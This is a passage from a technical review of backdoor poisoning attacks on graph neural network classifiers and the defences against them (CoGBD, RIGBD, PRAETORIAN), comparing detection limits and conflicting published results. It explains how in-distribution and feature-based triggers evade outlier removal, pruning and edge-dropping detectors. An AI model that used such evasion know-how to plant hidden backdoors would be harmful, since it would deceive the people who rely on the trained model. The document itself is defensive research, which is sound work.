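A trigger node's features don't reveal whether the model will associate the node with the target class. The model learns that association from the victims' labels, which DOMINANT doesn't use.

Suppose 90 labeled PubMed papers, 30 from each of the three classes, have a neighbour with a certain kind of feature vector. An attacker attaches trigger nodes of that kind to 40 other papers and labels all 40 as the target class. Now 70 of the 130 papers with such a neighbour have the target label, or 54% instead of a third. If this kind of neighbour were unrelated to the label, we would expect about 43 to have the target label, with a standard deviation of about five. The imbalance is very unlikely to be chance, but an anomaly score that ignores labels can't reflect it.

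Extending the detector to use labels is difficult. The defender doesn't know which kind of neighbour to examine, and if there are many kinds to check, some will show a label imbalance by chance. More importantly, an association between a kind of neighbour and a label is not suspicious in itself, because clean data contain many such associations. For example, papers tend to cite their own field, so a neighbour's features often predict a paper's class, and GNNs rely on this.

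Checking whether each label fits its paper can also flag many clean papers. About 1,970 PubMed papers have training labels. If a model's predictions differed from 15% of those labels, matching its usual error rate, it would flag nearly 300 papers, while the attack has only 40 victims. A model trained on the poisoned graph may also have learned the false labels and so fail to flag them. In a clean-label attack such as DPSBA, the victims' labels are all true, so there are no false labels to find.

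Some backdoor research uses a distance measure that accounts for the target label. One example comes from TrojAI, a US research programme on detecting backdoors. The Indiana University Bloomington team's chapter in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) relates detectability to the total variation distance between a "primary" distribution and a "backdoor" distribution. The team defines the backdoor distribution using the trigger, the target label and the inputs that the trigger causes the model to misclassify. That distance could be large even if the trigger's features were perfectly typical.

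### Tests that can exceed the limit

The 8% limit applies only when the feature distance is 0.05 and the test uses one node's features. A test that uses other information has its own distance and therefore its own limit.

Neighbours are one source of such information. Suppose a graph has equal numbers of physics and biology papers, and 98% of clean papers are surrounded by papers from their own field. An attacker gives each trigger node the features of a random physics or biology paper, regardless of where the node goes. The trigger features have the same distribution as clean ones, so a test of features alone catches 3% of triggers at a 3% false-alarm rate. But half of the trigger nodes are surrounded by papers from the other field, so flagging nodes that don't match their neighbours catches 50% of triggers at a 2% false-alarm rate.

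Measurements on real triggers suggest that trigger nodes resemble their neighbours less than clean nodes do. Pan and Chen compared each node's features with the combined features of its neighbours. On PubMed, the average cosine similarity was 0.265 for clean nodes and 0.004 for DPGBA's trigger nodes. These averages don't give a detection rate, which also depends on how much the similarity varies from node to node.

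A test can also examine many nodes together. If some set of feature vectors is 5 percentage points more common among triggers than among clean nodes, one node reveals little. Among $n$ triggers, however, the expected number in that set is higher by $0.05n$, while random variation grows only with the square root of $n$. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* gives a minimum for the distance between groups of $n$ independent samples,

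$$\delta_n\ge 1-2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$$

where $\delta$ is the distance for a single sample. At $\delta=0.05$, the formula guarantees nothing until $n$ reaches 555, and it guarantees a distance of 0.95 at about 2,950. PubMed's 120 trigger nodes are too few for this guarantee, though the actual distance may be well above the minimum. OGB-arxiv's 1,695 would have a distance of at least 0.76.

The formula assumes that the defender already has a group made up only of triggers to compare with a group of clean nodes. In a poisoned graph, the two are mixed. Trigger nodes make up only 0.75% of the PubMed training graph, so a distance of 0.05 between triggers and clean nodes changes the overall distribution by less than 0.0004. For a change that small, the guarantee would require nearly ten million nodes. A joint test therefore needs a way to group suspected triggers first, for example by the edges between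 them or the label their victims share.

Repetition can make in-distribution triggers much easier to detect. SBA-Samp, for example, takes the features of its trigger nodes from nodes in the training graph and reuses one trigger for every victim. If it copies whole feature vectors, each trigger node is ordinary by itself. But on PubMed, a search for duplicates would easily find 40 copies of the same three vectors, each containing 500 word weights. Attacks with a different trigger for each victim avoid exact copies, although their generators can still produce outputs that are too similar. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that a generator can turn many different inputs into the same output.

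DOMINANT trains on the whole poisoned graph, so it could in principle use such repetition to score triggers in the training data. But when triggers arrive after training, the detector and its threshold are already fixed, so the limit applies to each new trigger node.

### Why passing six detectors proves little about the distance

If a test of node features catches 90% of triggers with 3% false alarms, the distance must be at least 0.87. But a failed test doesn't show that the distance is small, because the test may not measure whatever differs. Six failed tests don't show it either, especially when all six depend on reconstruction error.

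SBA-Gen draws its trigger features from a bell curve fitted to the features of real nodes, and outlier removal barely affected the attack.

Yet these features should be easy to recognize in Cora's original data, where every entry is 0 or 1. Suppose a word appears in 1% of papers. Its mean is 0.01 and its standard deviation is about 0.1. About 46% of values drawn from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation are negative, and almost none are exactly 0 or 1. Unless the attacker rounds the values, almost every trigger node has a feature vector that no clean paper could have. The distance is then close to 1, and a check for impossible values would catch the triggers without false alarms.

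A simplified calculation shows how a reconstruction-based detector can miss an in-distribution trigger. Assume that each of Cora's 1,433 words appears independently in 1% of papers, and that the decoder returns the average value of 0.01 for every word. The expected squared feature error of a clean paper is the sum of the words' variances, about 14.2. The trigger's entries have the same variances, so it has the same expected error.

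Errors would vary more among clean papers than among triggers. Most clean papers would have squared errors between about 7 and 22, depending on how many words they contain, while most triggers would fall between about 13 and 15. The triggers could not be real word vectors, but their errors lie close to the clean mean. A real decoder does more than return averages, so DOMINANT's scores would not follow these numbers exactly. Still, features that no clean node has can produce errors close to the clean mean, like those Zhang and Dai plotted for DPGBA.

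## Comparing a node with its neighbourhood

A trigger node can have ordinary features and still be out of place among its neighbours. DOMINANT compares a node with its neighbours only indirectly. Pan and Chen's defence, CoGBD (Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense), compares them directly and lowered DPGBA's ASR to almost zero on all four datasets. They also offer a proof that every effective attack creates this kind of mismatch, but they assume much of the conclusion.

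### Feature-based homophily

Pan and Chen define the feature-based homophily of a node $v$ as

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{feat}}(v)=\text{sim}\big(x_v,\ \text{AGGR}\{x_u : u\in N(v)\}\big)$$

where sim is a measure of similarity. Unlike in message passing, the aggregate leaves out the node's own features. Their measurements use cosine similarity.

For example, the features of a node's three neighbours might be (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.67, 0.33). The node's homophily is then 0.89 if its own features are (1, 0) and 0.45 if they are (0, 1).

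Similarity pruning also uses cosines, but it compares a node with one neighbour at a time. A paper with features (1, 1) that cites one paper with (1, 0) and another with (0, 1) has a cosine of only 0.71 with each of them, but its homophily is 1. Some interdisciplinary papers therefore look less anomalous when they are compared with all their neighbours together than when they are compared with each one separately, as in pruning.

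The table shows the averages that Pan and Chen measured on poisoned graphs.

| Nodes | Cora | PubMed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean nodes | 0.177 | 0.265 | 0.320 | 0.835 |
| GTA trigger nodes | −0.117 | −0.046 | −0.106 | −0.101 |
| UGBA trigger nodes | 0.158 | 0.202 | 0.277 | 0.800 |
| DPGBA trigger nodes | 0.069 | 0.004 | −0.103 | 0.091 |
| GTA victims | 0.133 | 0.144 | 0.227 | 0.585 |
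| UGBA victims | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.265 | 0.710 |
| DPGBA victims | 0.142 | 0.178 | 0.272 | 0.525 |

On OGB-arxiv, UGBA's trigger nodes are almost as similar to their neighbours as clean nodes are, with a cosine similarity of 0.80 compared with 0.83. Outlier removal still stops UGBA there because its trigger features are too large in magnitude, which cosine similarity ignores. The anomaly detector DOMINANT does not flag DPGBA's triggers, but they bear little resemblance to their neighbours, with a homophily of only 0.09.

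Pan and Chen attribute the difference to what each generator is trained to do. A trigger node's neighbours are mostly its victim and the other nodes of the same trigger. DPGBA's training objective has no term that rewards a trigger node for resembling these neighbours. UGBA trains its generator to make trigger nodes resemble the victim, which also tends to make them resemble each other.

The negative cosine for DPGBA on Flickr raises doubt about how typical its triggers are. Flickr's features are word counts, which are never negative, and two vectors without negative entries cannot have a negative cosine. Unless the experiments centred the features around zero, some DPGBA trigger nodes must have negative entries that no real image has. Such triggers would be typical by DOMINANT's score but not under the marginal distribution, and a check for negative entries would find them.

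### How CoGBD scores a node

CoGBD trains an autoencoder on the poisoned graph. A two-layer GCN turns each node into a code, and two small decoders work from that code. One predicts the node's own features, $\hat{x}_i$, and the other predicts the combined features of its neighbours, $\hat{m}_i$. The anomaly score adds three squared errors:

$$e_i=\lVert x_i-\hat{x}_i\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert m_i-\hat{m}_i\rVert^2+\beta\lVert x_i-\hat{m}_i\rVert^2$$

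The first term, the node-feature term, resembles DOMINANT's feature error. The second, the neighbourhood term, is high when the real neighbourhood, $m_i$, is hard to predict. The third, the cross-level term, compares the node's real features with its predicted neighbourhood. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the last two terms count. Pan and Chen's formula for $m_i$ sums the neighbours' features, but elsewhere they describe averaging them. Averaging seems more likely, since a sum would give nodes high scores just for having many neighbours.

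The second and third terms work as a pair, because training pulls the same prediction, $\hat{m}_i$, towards both the neighbourhood and the node. If the two differ, no prediction can match both. Even a decoder that could output anything would do best by choosing a point between them, which leaves an error of

$$\frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}\,\lVert x_i-m_i\rVert^2$$

This follows from the formula for the score, although Pan and Chen don't derive it. Suppose a trigger node has features (0, 1), its neighbourhood average is (1, 0) and both weights equal 1. The squared distance between the features and the average is 2, so the node's score is at least 1 however well the autoencoder has learned the trigger. DOMINANT's score has no such minimum, so a DOMINANT autoencoder that learned the same trigger perfectly could give it a score of zero.

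The minimum also disappears if either weight is zero. Without the cross-level term, the decoder can simply copy the neighbourhood, and without the neighbourhood term it can copy the node. This would explain what happened on OGB-arxiv when Pan and Chen removed one term at a time:

| ASR after the defence | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.00% | 2.88% | 0.06% |
| Without the node-feature term | 0.00% | 55.66% | 0.08% |
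| Without the neighbourhood term | 0.06% | 42.74% | 78.46% |
| Without the cross-level term | 23.00% | 54.16% | 79.31% |

CoGBD stopped DPGBA without its node-feature term, but removing either of the other two terms restored most of the attack. The autoencoder, training method and triggers were otherwise the same, so this is strong evidence that the defence relies on the mismatch between nodes and their neighbourhoods. UGBA's triggers fit their neighbours much better, and CoGBD needed all three terms to stop them.

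CoGBD also needs less computation than DOMINANT on large graphs. It does not predict the full matrix of edges, so its computation grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges instead of the square of the number of nodes.

### Training the classifier on suspect data

CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the highest scores. It treats flagged nodes without training labels as suspected trigger nodes and cuts their edges. Flagged nodes with labels are suspected victims, and these stay in the graph. The classifier then trains on

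$$\sum_{v\in V_L} w_v^L\,\ell(v)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{v\in V_S} w_v^S\,\ell(v)$$

where $\ell(v)$ is the usual loss for predicting a node's given label, $V_L$ contains the labeled nodes and $V_S$ the suspected victims. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the classifier away from the labels of suspected victims. Pan and Chen found that a strength of $\lambda=0.1$ usually worked well.

The weights $w^L$ and $w^S$ reduce the effect of mistakes. The higher a node's anomaly score, the less its label counts in the first sum and the more it counts in the second. The published formula for a node's suspicion level assigns low suspicion to high-scoring nodes, but the surrounding explanation makes clear that the sign is a misprint. With the sign corrected and a typical setting, a node with an average score has a suspicion of 0.5, and a node two standard deviations above average has a suspicion of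 0.98. When Pan and Chen dropped the weights, clean accuracy under DPGBA fell from 66.0% to 63.4% and the ASR rose from 0.06% to 4.4%.

CoGBD's training stage must have made the classifier resist the triggers on Cora, because removing triggers could not have produced the results alone. As described earlier, a model trained on a clean Cora graph still assigned about 35% of triggered nodes to the target class, yet DPGBA's ASR after CoGBD was 0%. A classifier that never predicted the target class would also have an ASR of 0%, but it would misclassify every clean node of that class. Because Cora has only seven classes and PubMed three, this would probably have noticeably lowered accuracy. Clean accuracy was instead 84.7% on Cora and 85.5% on PubMed, about two points higher than without the defence.

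How the classifier learns this resistance is less clear. If it trains on the graph after CoGBD has cut the suspected trigger nodes' edges, a victim whose whole trigger was found no longer has a trigger attached, so pushing the classifier away from that victim's label teaches it little about triggers. The classifier would have to learn the resistance from triggers that the detector missed.

### How many triggers and victims it finds

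On OGB-arxiv, CoGBD detected 69% of DPGBA's trigger nodes and 86% of its victims. In repeated experiments at the same budget, it detected a similar share of trigger nodes but only 77% to 80% of victims.

The reported shares also give an estimate of how many clean nodes CoGBD flagged. On PubMed, it found all 480 DPGBA trigger nodes and 78% of the 160 victims, about 605 nodes in total. This is more than 3% of the training graph, but 3% of the whole dataset, with the triggers included, is 606 nodes. If Pan and Chen calculated the cut-off that way, nearly every flagged node belonged to the attack, and CoGBD missed some victims only because it had reached its limit. On OGB-arxiv, the same rule flags about 5,130 nodes, of which about 1,660 belonged to the attack, so roughly two thirds were false alarms. On Cora, the reported shares imply about 107 correctly flagged nodes. This is more than 3% of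 either the training graph or the whole dataset with triggers, so the cut-off must have been higher than stated or the attack smaller.

Detection of DPGBA's trigger nodes depends heavily on the size of the trigger. The following results are for OGB-arxiv.

| Nodes per trigger | Trigger nodes found | Victims found | ASR after CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 62% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 94% | 66% | 0.00% |
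| 3 | 70% | 77% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 20% | 89% | 0.00% |
| 5 | 18% | 94% | 0.01% |

Pan and Chen conclude that larger triggers are easier to detect, which is true of the victims but not of DPGBA's trigger nodes. The node in a one-node trigger has only the victim as a neighbour, so no other neighbours offset a mismatch between the two. In a five-node trigger, a node can have the four other trigger nodes as neighbours. If they resemble it, it matches its neighbourhood well, while the victim gains more neighbours unlike itself. The low ASR in every row shows that CoGBD can stop the attack without finding most of the trigger nodes.

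### SPEAR: a trigger without extra nodes

*SPEAR* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack that changes a few features of existing nodes and leaves the graph's nodes and edges as they are. Pan and Chen describe it as targeting features that strongly influence classification. In their experiments, the trigger covered about 29 feature entries on Cora, ten on PubMed and Flickr, and five of the 128 on OGB-arxiv. The victim node carries the trigger in its own features, so there is no separate trigger node to find.

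| ASR for SPEAR | No defence | Outlier removal | Pruning | CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 97.3% | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
| PubMed | 92.8% | 90.0% | 95.4% | 7.3% |
| Flickr | 100.0% | 90.4% | 95.9% | 0.0% |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.6% | 72.6% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

Outlier removal can miss a change to a few of a node's features because reconstruction error covers all of them. Suppose each of PubMed's 500 features normally adds 0.01 to the squared error, and ten altered features each add 0.1 instead. The total rises from 5.0 to 5.9. DOMINANT uses the square root of this total, which rises by only 9%. Many clean papers will have errors that differ from the average by more than that.

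The second problem is that even perfect detection would not be enough to remove SPEAR's trigger. Pan and Chen's version of outlier removal cuts the edges of flagged nodes, which disconnects a trigger made of added nodes but leaves SPEAR's trigger in the victim's features. Cutting the victim's edges also removes the genuine neighbours that would have diluted the trigger during message passing. Pruning has the same limitation, and SPEAR's ASR rose slightly after pruning on three of the four datasets.

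CoGBD found every SPEAR victim on all four datasets, though this is easier to explain on some datasets than on others. On OGB-arxiv, the victims' average homophily was 0.085, compared with 0.814 for clean nodes. Changing only five entries of a node's vector can lower homophily that much only if the changes are large. If a node started at the clean average, and the entries of its own vector and its neighbourhood's were all about the same size, the five altered entries would have to be about 14 times as large as the rest, even if every change pointed away from the neighbourhood. A simple check of each feature's normal range might catch changes that large.

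On Flickr, however, the victims averaged 0.310 and clean nodes 0.320. That gap is probably too small to explain how CoGBD found every victim. Its score measures distances, so it also responds to the size of the features, which may have exposed the victims. For SPEAR, Pan and Chen repeated the test of individual terms only on OGB-arxiv, where removing any one term left the ASR below 1%.

SPEAR also defeats RIGBD, a defence that drops edges and looks for nodes whose predictions change. Against RIGBD, SPEAR's attack success rate was still between 62% and 100%.

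### Does every effective attack lower homophily?

Pan and Chen state as a theorem that, for any effective graph backdoor attack, the average feature-based homophily of backdoored nodes is lower than that of clean nodes. If this were true, an attacker could not avoid leaving a mismatch. Their proof uses a GNN without nonlinear steps, averages the neighbours' features and measures similarity by the dot product instead of the cosine. It relies on four assumptions:

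- The average homophily of clean nodes is at least as high as the average over the whole graph.
- The direction that moves a victim towards the target class points, on average, away from its neighbours' features.
- When an attack changes features, any part of the change that does not help the attack does not make victims more like their neighbours.
- When an attack adds nodes, the average homophily of its victims falls by at least some fixed amount.

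Most of the conclusion follows directly from the first assumption. If a graph consists only of clean and backdoored nodes, its overall average lies between the averages of the two groups, so if the clean nodes' average is at or above the overall average, the backdoored nodes' average must be at or below it. For attacks that add nodes, such as DPGBA, the fourth assumption also includes the drop that the theorem is supposed to prove.

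The fourth assumption can fail for a trigger like UGBA's. If a victim node and its two neighbours all have features (1, 0), the dot product of the victim with its neighbourhood average is 1. Adding a trigger node with features (20, 4) moves the average to (7.33, 1.33) and raises the dot product to 7.33, so the victim fits its neighbourhood better by the measure used in the proof. The cosine similarity falls only slightly, from 1 to 0.98.

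An attacker could also choose victims that fit their neighbourhoods unusually well. If the attack lowers the victims' homophily from 0.5 to 0.4 and the clean average is 0.3, the victims still fit their neighbourhoods better than the average clean node does.

The second assumption may not hold for clean-label attacks. *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) describes CGBA, which puts its trigger into the features of nodes that already belong to the target class. When linked nodes tend to share a class, most neighbours of such a node also belong to the target class, so shifting its features towards that class need not make them less similar to its neighbours' features. Its inventors claim that CGBA keeps the features of neighbouring nodes similar. Pan and Chen did not test CoGBD against it.

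A variant of DPGBA comes closer to testing the theorem on in-distribution triggers. Zhang and Dai added UGBA's similarity term to DPGBA's objective, then pruned the roughly 10% of edges that joined the least similar nodes. The variant's ASR was still 91.8% on Cora, 88.6% on PubMed, 94.7% on Flickr and 90.4% on OGB-arxiv. Its triggers evidently resembled their victims closely enough that many of the edges connecting them were not pruned.

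This is compatible with the theorem, because Zhang and Dai did not measure homophily, and an edge can survive a 10% cut and still be less similar than the average clean edge. UGBA uses the same similarity term, and its trigger nodes remain slightly below the clean average on every dataset. But the theorem gives no minimum gap, and a very small gap is of little use to a detector.

It's also unclear whether the variant still passes outlier removal. Zhang and Dai report results for outlier removal beside the pruning results, but the ASR and clean accuracy figures match those for ordinary DPGBA to the last digit, so they probably come from the ordinary version. If one set of triggers could pass both tests, it would weaken the two signals that CoGBD relies on, unusual features and a mismatch with the neighbours. Testing CoGBD on such triggers would reveal more about its limits than the theorem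 does. The evidence that ordinary DPGBA triggers have low homophily is strong on these four datasets, but there is no proof that future attacks must share this property.

### Why pruning results for DPGBA disagree

Ordinary DPGBA's low homophily suggests that pruning should work against it. Pan and Chen found that pruning worked on three datasets, but Yang and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on any of them. The table gives the ASR before and after pruning, with Zhang and Dai's variant in the last column.

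| Dataset | Pan and Chen | Yang and colleagues | Zhang and Dai, with the similarity term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 96.6% → 20.8% | 94.4% → 91.7% | 91.8% after pruning |
| PubMed | 99.0% → 40.7% | 95.2% → 93.2% | 88.6% after pruning |
| Flickr | 100.0% → 91.7% | 91.7% → 90.9% | 94.7% after pruning |
| OGB-arxiv | 96.8% → 0.2% | 92.3% → 90.9% | 90.4% after pruning |

The similarity term would explain most of the gap if Yang and colleagues trained DPGBA with it and Pan and Chen trained it without. Pan and Chen class DPGBA as an attack with no similarity constraint, and the low homophily they measured is consistent with that. Yang and colleagues' figures are within five percentage points of the variant's on every dataset, which suggests that they used the variant. But attacks that survive a defence often have an ASR of around 90%, so the match doesn't establish this.

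Differences in procedure explain less. Yang and colleagues prune before training but not at test time. But on OGB-arxiv, a classifier trained without triggers assigned only about 5% of nodes with in-distribution triggers to the target class. If pruning had disconnected the triggers in the training graph, the ASR should have been much closer to 5% than to 91%. Budgets can't explain the OGB-arxiv results either, because both papers used 565 victims there.

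Pan and Chen's result for Flickr also needs another explanation. DPGBA's trigger nodes had their lowest homophily there, yet pruning barely reduced the attack. The trigger nodes may have differed mostly from each other rather than from the victim. A trigger node's homophily depends on all its neighbours, including other trigger nodes, but pruning stops the attack only if it cuts the edges that lead to the victim. If the node attached to the victim resembles it, that edge can survive even when the trigger nodes differ from each other.

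The choice of threshold probably matters too. Both papers also tested GNNGuard, which gives less weight to edges between dissimilar nodes, so it should succeed in roughly the same cases as pruning. On OGB-arxiv, Pan and Chen found that DPGBA's ASR was 96.8% with GNNGuard and 0.2% with pruning. On Cora, Yang and colleagues found the reverse, with 18.1% for GNNGuard and 91.7% for pruning. The similarity term alone can't account for such large differences between two similarity-based defences against the same attack in the same paper.

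The extra term is therefore the most plausible reason for the gap on OGB-arxiv, but this is unconfirmed. Comparing the cosine similarities of the edges between triggers and victims in the two sets of experiments would show whether the triggers differed or only the pruning did.

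## Testing how trigger nodes act together and on predictions

Outlier removal, pruning and CoGBD find triggers from features and edges, but don't measure the effect an attacker wants, which is a change in the victim's predicted class. RIGBD (Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense) and PRAETORIAN do measure changes in predictions. RIGBD drops edges at random and flags nodes whose predictions change sharply. PRAETORIAN hides one node's features at a time and measures how far its neighbours' predictions shift. It also measures how well a node's surroundings predict its features, which is more reliable against DPGBA. Each defence's paper reports that the defence almost completely stops DPGBA, but the PRAETORIAN experiments contradict this result for RIGBD.

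### Dropping edges at random

For any trigger to work, whether typical or extreme, the victim's predicted class has to depend on whether the trigger is attached. Zhang and colleagues designed RIGBD around this requirement. Removing the edge between the victim and the trigger should change the prediction sharply, while removing a genuine citation usually should not. They tested this on OGB-arxiv by training a GNN on a graph with 565 DPGBA triggers and removing each node's edges one at a time. Removing trigger edges generally changed the predictions far more than removing clean ones.

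Testing edges singly is slow, and it fails when two edges connect the trigger to its victim, because the remaining edge still carries the trigger's features. RIGBD instead drops every edge with probability $\beta$, usually one half, and repeats this for $K$ rounds. A node's score is the total change in its prediction,

$$s(i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{KL}\big(p_i,\,p_i^{k}\big)$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction with all edges in place, $p_i^k$ is the prediction in round $k$, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. On OGB-arxiv, ten rounds took 0.09 seconds, compared with 42.56 seconds for testing edges singly.

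In 20 rounds, a trigger attached by one edge is disconnected about ten times. A trigger attached by two edges is disconnected only when both drop in the same round, which happens five times on average. With three edges, the average is 2.5, and there is a 7% chance that the trigger is never disconnected. Extra edges therefore lower a victim's score but seldom protect it completely.

RIGBD also leaves a node's own features out of the average when it computes these scores. If a paper has four neighbours, its own features normally make up a fifth of the average. Dropping two neighbours raises that share to a third, so the prediction could change even without a trigger. If the average covers only neighbours, losing some at random doesn't systematically shift it towards any particular kind of feature.

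Zhang and colleagues found that the scores clearly separate victims from clean nodes. With UGBA triggers and ten rounds, victims averaged 12.7 on Cora and 10.7 on OGB-arxiv. Clean nodes with one to three links, which should be the least stable, averaged less than 0.8 on both. The gap was narrower on Texas, where linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. Victims there averaged 4.1, and clean nodes averaged up to 1.5.

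To choose a cut-off, RIGBD takes the label of the highest-scoring node as the target class. It then goes down the ranking and stops when two nodes in a row have other labels. This rule needs no estimate of the number of victims, and it rarely flags many nodes on clean graphs. But it relies heavily on the top of the ranking. If a clean node from another class came first, followed by two victims, RIGBD would flag only the clean node.

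### How much RIGBD's theorems explain

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as theoretically guaranteed. Their first theorem states that random dropping leaves a clean node's expected representation unchanged. The second limits how far the representation in one round, $h_i^k$, can stray from that expectation:

$$P\Big(\big\lVert h_i^k-\mathbb{E}[h_i]\big\rVert_2\ge t\Big)\le 2M\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2\rho^2B^2M}\right)$$

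Here $M$ is the number of features, $d$ is the number of neighbours left after dropping, $B$ is the largest absolute feature value, and $\rho$ is the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch a vector.

For ordinary nodes this limit is too loose to be useful. After the weights are applied, an average of such features has length at most $\rho B\sqrt{M}$. OGB-arxiv has 128 features and about 14 links per paper, so about seven neighbours remain in a typical round. The right-hand side is then above 1 for every $t$ smaller than 1.26 times that maximum length, and a probability limit above 1 rules nothing out. A node would need more than 1,100 remaining neighbours to get any guarantee against deviations of a tenth of the maximum length.

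The third theorem gives $K\beta$ as the expected number of rounds in which a single-edge trigger is disconnected, and assumes that the prediction changes greatly in each of those rounds. This assumption is reasonable when the victim's true class differs from the target class, but much less so when the two are the same, because the genuine neighbours then support the same prediction as the trigger. Zhang and colleagues accordingly describe RIGBD as a defence against attacks that use false labels. The main evidence for RIGBD is the large measured gap between victims and clean nodes.

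### Why deleting triggers is not enough

RIGBD doesn't delete the nodes it flags. It keeps the suspected victims, with their triggers attached, and trains a new classifier to minimize

$$\sum_{v\in V_S}\log f(v)_t+\sum_{v\in V_L\setminus V_S}\ell(v)$$

where $V_S$ contains the suspected victims, $V_L$ contains the labeled nodes, $f(v)_t$ is the predicted probability of the target class and $\ell$ is the usual loss. The first sum falls as that probability falls. It is −0.1 per victim at a probability of 0.9 and −4.6 at 0.01. The classifier therefore learns from examples in which a trigger is present and the target class is the wrong answer.

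With two rounds and a drop rate of 10%, RIGBD found only 17.4% of DPGBA's victims on OGB-arxiv, or about 98 of 565. Training against those victims' labels still lowered the attack success rate to 1.86%. When Zhang and colleagues instead deleted those victims' triggers and trained normally, the rate stayed at around 80%. The triggers come from one generator and have similar patterns, so training a model to resist some of them also helps it resist the others. Deleting some triggers doesn't train the model to resist the rest, which can still plant the backdoor.

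Finding and removing every trigger from the training data wouldn't completely solve the problem either, because even a model trained on a clean graph responds to some in-distribution triggers.

Yang and colleagues obtained a similar result with PRAETORIAN. Their full method, which also trains against the false labels, had an average ASR of 0.55% over four attacks and four datasets. Deleting the detected nodes and retraining normally left the ASR at 66%. In their main results, the average was 53% for outlier removal and 62% for pruning, so better detection alone can't explain PRAETORIAN's large lead over those two defences. Outlier removal might do much better against GTA and UGBA if it were followed by the same kind of training, although against DPGBA it would have few correctly identified triggers to train on.

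### The dispute over RIGBD

Zhang and colleagues report that RIGBD reduces DPGBA's ASR to almost zero on all six of their main datasets, while clean accuracy improves or stays within about a point of the undefended model's. Pan and Chen also found RIGBD effective, but Yang and colleagues found that the attack usually still worked. The table gives the ASR after RIGBD, with each paper's number of victims in brackets.

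| Dataset | Zhang and colleagues | Pan and Chen | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.01% (40) | 12.4% (40) | 75.5% (10) |
| PubMed | 0.03% (160) | 1.6% (160) | 95.9% (40) |
| Flickr | 0.00% (160) | 9.8% (160) | 85.7% (160) |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.00% (565) | 0.02% (565) | 61.5% (565) |

The values in the first column are only a rough guide. Cora has about 270 triggered test papers, so a single success across five runs would give an average of 0.07%. A value of 0.01% must come from a different calculation or an error. The ASR may still have been very low, and Pan and Chen, who were promoting a rival defence, also obtained low values.

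Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to RIGBD's sensitivity to attack strength. In their test with UGBA, reducing the number of victims from 40 to 10 and a pruning threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the ASR after RIGBD from 0.44% to 92.44%. Since they changed both settings together, the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

The number of victims can't explain the results on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where all three papers used the same number. It probably doesn't explain the results on Cora either, where Zhang and colleagues tested DPGBA with only ten victims. RIGBD found 90% of them and lowered the ASR from 87.8% to 0.05%. On PubMed, with 20 victims, RIGBD lowered the ASR from 90.7% to 0.01%.

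Yang and colleagues' second explanation is redundancy. If a trigger has many connections, dropping some leaves enough to keep the prediction stable. This seems at odds with the first explanation, because it implies that strong attacks are hard to defend against, whereas their UGBA test suggests that weak ones are. Redundancy could still contribute on OGB-arxiv, where their version of DPGBA attached each trigger by three edges, while Zhang and colleagues tested one and two. But on Cora the attack used a single edge, and RIGBD still failed. RIGBD also failed against GTA on OGB-arxiv, with an ASR of 94.6%, although Yang and colleagues describe GTA there as acting through a single trigger node.

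Another possible explanation is that RIGBD was implemented or tuned differently, as clean accuracy on PubMed suggests. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, RIGBD lowered this accuracy by between 2.4 and 6.5 percentage points under all four attacks. Under DPGBA it fell from 83.4% to 78.6%, whereas in the other two papers it stayed within a point of the undefended value. Merely missing the victims would have left the classifier almost unchanged, so a loss of several points suggests that RIGBD was training against the correct labels of many clean nodes, or that the final classifier was different. Yang and colleagues do not report how many victims RIGBD found, so we can't tell from their results whether its detector or its training step failed.

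On balance, the evidence favours RIGBD at the larger budgets, where two separate groups found it effective. At the smaller budgets on Cora and PubMed, one group found that it worked and another found that it failed.

### PRAETORIAN's two scores

Yang and colleagues, who released PRAETORIAN in May 2026, score individual nodes in two ways. The first score, internal correlation, is the test mentioned earlier that predicts a node's hidden features from its surroundings. An autoencoder trains on the poisoned graph with a random tenth of the nodes hidden at a time. PRAETORIAN then hides each candidate node $i$ in turn and computes

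$$S_{\text{int}}(i)=\frac{1}{\big(1-\cos(x_i,\,x_i')\big)^{3}}$$

where $x_i$ is the node's real feature vector and $x_i'$ is the prediction. A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and one of 0.9 gives a score of 1,000, so the score singles out nodes whose features the network predicts very accurately. Like pruning, it ignores the size of the features.

The second score is external influence. PRAETORIAN trains an ordinary classifier on the poisoned graph, hides one node's features and computes the average change in its neighbours' predictions:

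$$S_{\text{ext}}(i)=\frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j\in N(i)}\Big[\text{KL}(p_j\,\|\,\bar p_j)+\text{JS}(p_j\,\|\,\bar p_j)\Big]$$

Here $p_j$ is neighbour $j$'s prediction before the change, $\bar p_j$ is its prediction afterwards, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With two classes, if a neighbour's probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.2 and 0.8, the expression in brackets is 1.42. If they change only to 0.85 and 0.15, it is 0.014, about a hundred times smaller.

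External influence measures the same effect as RIGBD but assigns the score to the node that causes the change instead of the node whose prediction changes. It hides one node at a time, so if two trigger nodes can each control the victim's prediction, hiding one of them changes little. The same weakness led Zhang and colleagues to drop several edges at once.

### From scores to suspected nodes

PRAETORIAN gives more weight to whichever score flags more suspected nodes when used alone. This count is only a rough sign of reliability, but against DPGBA on PubMed, switching to equal weights reduced the share of trigger nodes found from 100% to 45%.

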